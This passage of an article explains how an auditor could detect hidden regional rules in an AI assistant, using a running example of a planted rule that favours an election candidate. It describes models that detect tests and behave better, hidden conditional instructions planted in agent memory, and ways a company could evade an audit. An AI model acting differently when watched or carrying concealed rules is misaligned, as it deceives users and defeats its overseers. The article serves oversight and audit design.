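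A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this among the reasons why tests of a finished model are not enough. Matched prompts do not solve the problem, because an assistant that detects the test in both countries may give balanced answers in both, and the auditor will then see no difference.

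Replaying real requests is a better defence. A model receives only its input, so it can't tell an exact copy of a real conversation, including the system prompt, from the original. The auditor can take questions that users in country A have already asked, with their permission or with personal details removed, and change only the country. Agents are harder to test this way because the auditor has to simulate websites, files and other people's replies, and mistakes in the simulation may reveal the test.

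The company's software could recognise an auditor's account and send its requests to a different model. The auditor should therefore send some requests through ordinary accounts that the company cannot link to the auditor.

### 4. Inspect internals with declared rules accounted for

AuditBench's results give a reason to examine a model's internals after the behavioural tests. Five tools that read or altered the models' internals raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the easier models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. The tools made little difference on comparable models that had learned from conversations. One tool, designed to make the models more honest, reduced the overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%.

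Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that the investigator sometimes used a tool too little or failed to separate its useful results from noise. A human auditor could make the same mistakes, so auditors should test each unusual internal signal with new matched prompts before drawing a conclusion from it.

In the running example, questions about politicians in country A might stand out when the auditor compares the model with a reference that has learned the declared poll rule. Even an auditor who had not thought of testing the candidates would then have a reason to do so. But the two rules are similar enough that the reference might also learn part of the hidden rule, and those questions would no longer stand out.

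### 5. Examine training data, reward rules and change records

Tests can show that the assistant favours a candidate, but the auditor needs the company's records to find out why. The relevant records include the fine-tuning examples, the instructions to the people who wrote or graded them, the rules used to score answers during reinforcement learning, and a log of who changed what.

If the auditor searches the fine-tuning data for the candidate's name and finds 400 answers from one contractor, none of which includes an unfavourable fact, that would be strong evidence of where the rule came from, although the contractor might have been careless rather than corrupt. A search for the name may also miss the cause. A reward rule that favours "respectful" answers about officials in country A could protect a candidate who holds office there, even if the rule doesn't mention the candidate's name.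 In the experiment with DeepSeek-R1's answers, 30 examples about Taiwan made another model more restrictive on other Chinese subjects.

The auditor can narrow the search by testing checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model from different points in training. If the first of 65 checkpoints gives balanced answers and the last gives slanted ones, the auditor can test the middle one and discard half the range. Six rounds of this will find the interval in which the slant appeared, provided that it persisted once it appeared. The auditor can then read the training data from that interval.

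This works only if the records are genuine. A company can make them harder to falsify later by publishing hashes of its data, code and settings before training starts, and a hash of each checkpoint when it is saved. The auditor can then pick a checkpoint, repeat the training from there with the recorded data, and check whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

Repeating all the training would take about as much computing as the original training. Checking a sample takes less, but if the company had tampered with one of 1,000 training intervals, an auditor who repeated ten at random would have only a 1% chance of choosing it. It may be better to repeat all of a short fine-tuning stage, where companies are likely to add regional rules. Different machines also round numbers slightly differently, so the auditor has to allow small mismatches, and minor tampering could go unnoticed among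 them.

Even a perfect match would show only that the recorded data produced the weights. The contractor's 400 slanted answers would be in the records, so repeating the training would reproduce their effect.

### 6. Confirm that users receive the audited model

An auditor might examine one model while the company serves another. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that users cannot check which model has answered them. For example, a service that routes requests between models could substitute a cheaper one, or an attacker could alter the answer on its way to the user.

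Anthropic's system, FlashProve, addresses this with a kind of cryptographic proof called a zkSNARK. The provider commits to a particular model and then proves that each response came from it. In general, proofs of this kind work as follows:

1. The provider publishes a commitment, a short string that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them.
2. The service answers a request and keeps a record of the calculation.
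3. The provider expresses the calculation as a very large set of equations, then produces a short proof that weights matching the commitment satisfy them.
4. The user or auditor checks the proof against the published commitment, the request and the answer.

In simplified form, the proof establishes that the provider knows values θ and *k* for which

$$
\mathrm{Com}(\theta, k) = C
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
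M_\theta(s, x; \rho) = y
$$

where *C* is the published commitment, θ is the weights and *k* is a secret random number that helps to hide them. The second equation says that the model, given system prompt *s* and request *x*, produces answer *y*. The random numbers ρ determine which token the model chooses when several are possible. The provider must fix ρ in advance, because it could otherwise search for values that make the committed model appear to have written another model's answer.

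For a regional audit, the provider would use the same *C* in countries A and B. Valid proofs from both countries would show that the same weights produced the answers. The provider could also commit to each country's system prompt, so the auditor could check which prompt the service used without making it public.

The method still takes a lot of computation. FlashProve is a prototype for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives its overhead as 70 to 95 times, and *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) describes the prototype as "intermediate progress". A company is unlikely to prove every answer with that overhead, but an auditor can ask for proofs of a random sample after the service has answered.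 If the company secretly used another model for 1% of answers, 299 proofs would give a 95% chance of catching it. If the overhead means 70 to 95 times the computation for an ordinary answer, those proofs would take as much computation as about 21,000 to 28,000 answers.

An auditor can answer the same question with fewer resources by using hardware attestation. A chip with a secret key measures the software and weights that the computer loads, then signs the measurement, and the auditor compares it with the measurement of the audited version. The auditor has to trust the chip's maker and assume that nobody has extracted the key. An auditor with a trusted copy of the model can also compare its typical answers statistically with the service's answers. This doesn't require special hardware, but it could easily miss a substitution that affects very few requests.

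None of these methods shows what the weights do. In the running example, the company could prove that every answer in country A came from the audited model, but the model would still contain the candidate rule. A proof about the model also doesn't apply to an output filter that removes facts afterwards, unless the proof covers the filter too.

### 7. Repeat after updates and monitor use

New weights, a revised system prompt or an automatic filter update can make an audit out of date, so the contract should list the changes that require new tests. The auditor can repeat some of the old questions to detect changes, but should add new questions in case the company has trained the model on the old ones.

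A system can also change while its weights stay the same. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains, someone can add a hidden conditional instruction to an assistant's memory, document store or plug-ins after release. The auditor would have to monitor those parts and check the hash of the weights.

For the poll rule, the company can count how many notices the assistant gives in each country. The number should be zero until 48 hours before a vote and then rise. The auditor should also test the live service during those 48 hours, because changing the date in a test may not activate every part of the real system.

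The candidate rule produces no notices to count, so the auditor has to compare answers. Suppose the assistant receives 500,000 requests a day from country A and 100 of them concern the candidate. If the auditor replays a random 1% as though they came from country B, only about one a day will concern the candidate. Replaying every request that names a politician would include nearly all 100 and probably reveal the rule within days. Rival campaigns could also report suspicious answers, if they have somewhere to send them.

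### What outside assessors can see now

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, six METR staff can use Anthropic's internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

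METR's first assessment under this arrangement examined how quickly Anthropic was improving its models and how much AI contributed to that. The work took 11 weeks and included about 15 interviews with staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but said Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The terms in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material.

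OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines the assessors' announcements with OpenAI's terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their alignment or control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected checkpoints, training data and records of training changes |
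| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Analysis of models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with a handful of models and their unedited reasoning |

The access is narrower than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages.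 OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Anthropic had made the same point about standards in September, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits "meta-transparency". Transluce can report which requests for access OpenAI declined, but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's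 board will receive Transluce's complete findings.

The announced subjects of the two companies' arrangements do not include regional differences. Either METR or Transluce might still add a comparison between countries, because METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines at OpenAI, and Transluce can use some of its own tests on the models available to it.

If an engineer told an auditor about the candidate rule, terms like Apollo's would prevent the auditor from publishing the conversation without OpenAI's confirmation. The auditor could still run the matched prompts on the public assistant and report the difference as an independent finding.

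Trade secrets are a stronger objection to publishing the records from step 5. Anthropic says it cannot share all its safety information, because some would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. A company can reasonably keep its training methods private, but it has a weaker case for hiding which facts its assistant leaves out in country A, since any user could discover that by comparing answers. The auditor could publish the behavioural results and give the full evidence to a regulator or an independent board committee. Readers could then check the behaviour themselves, but would have to trust the auditor about the training records.

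### What a passing audit would entitle the auditor to say

Suppose the company removes the candidate rule, and the auditor repeats the whole audit and finds no other mismatch. The auditor could then make a statement such as this:

> In November, we tested version 4 of the assistant with the settings served in countries A and B. The declared poll rule worked as described in all 59 tests. On the subjects in our published list, we found no undeclared difference larger than our stated tolerance. We checked a random sample of live answers and found no sign of a different model. We did not have access to the filter supplier's records.

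The auditor could also measure how reliable the audit is. Before the real audit, a second team prepares 20 copies of the model, plants a different country rule in each of ten copies and does not tell the auditor which ones. If the auditor finds all ten rules and flags none of the clean copies, the auditor can be 95% confident of finding at least 74% of similar rules. The figure would not apply to rules hidden more carefully than the second team's.

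The auditor could not say that the model has no hidden conditions, or that the poll rule is lawful or fair. The statement would also expire with the next significant update.
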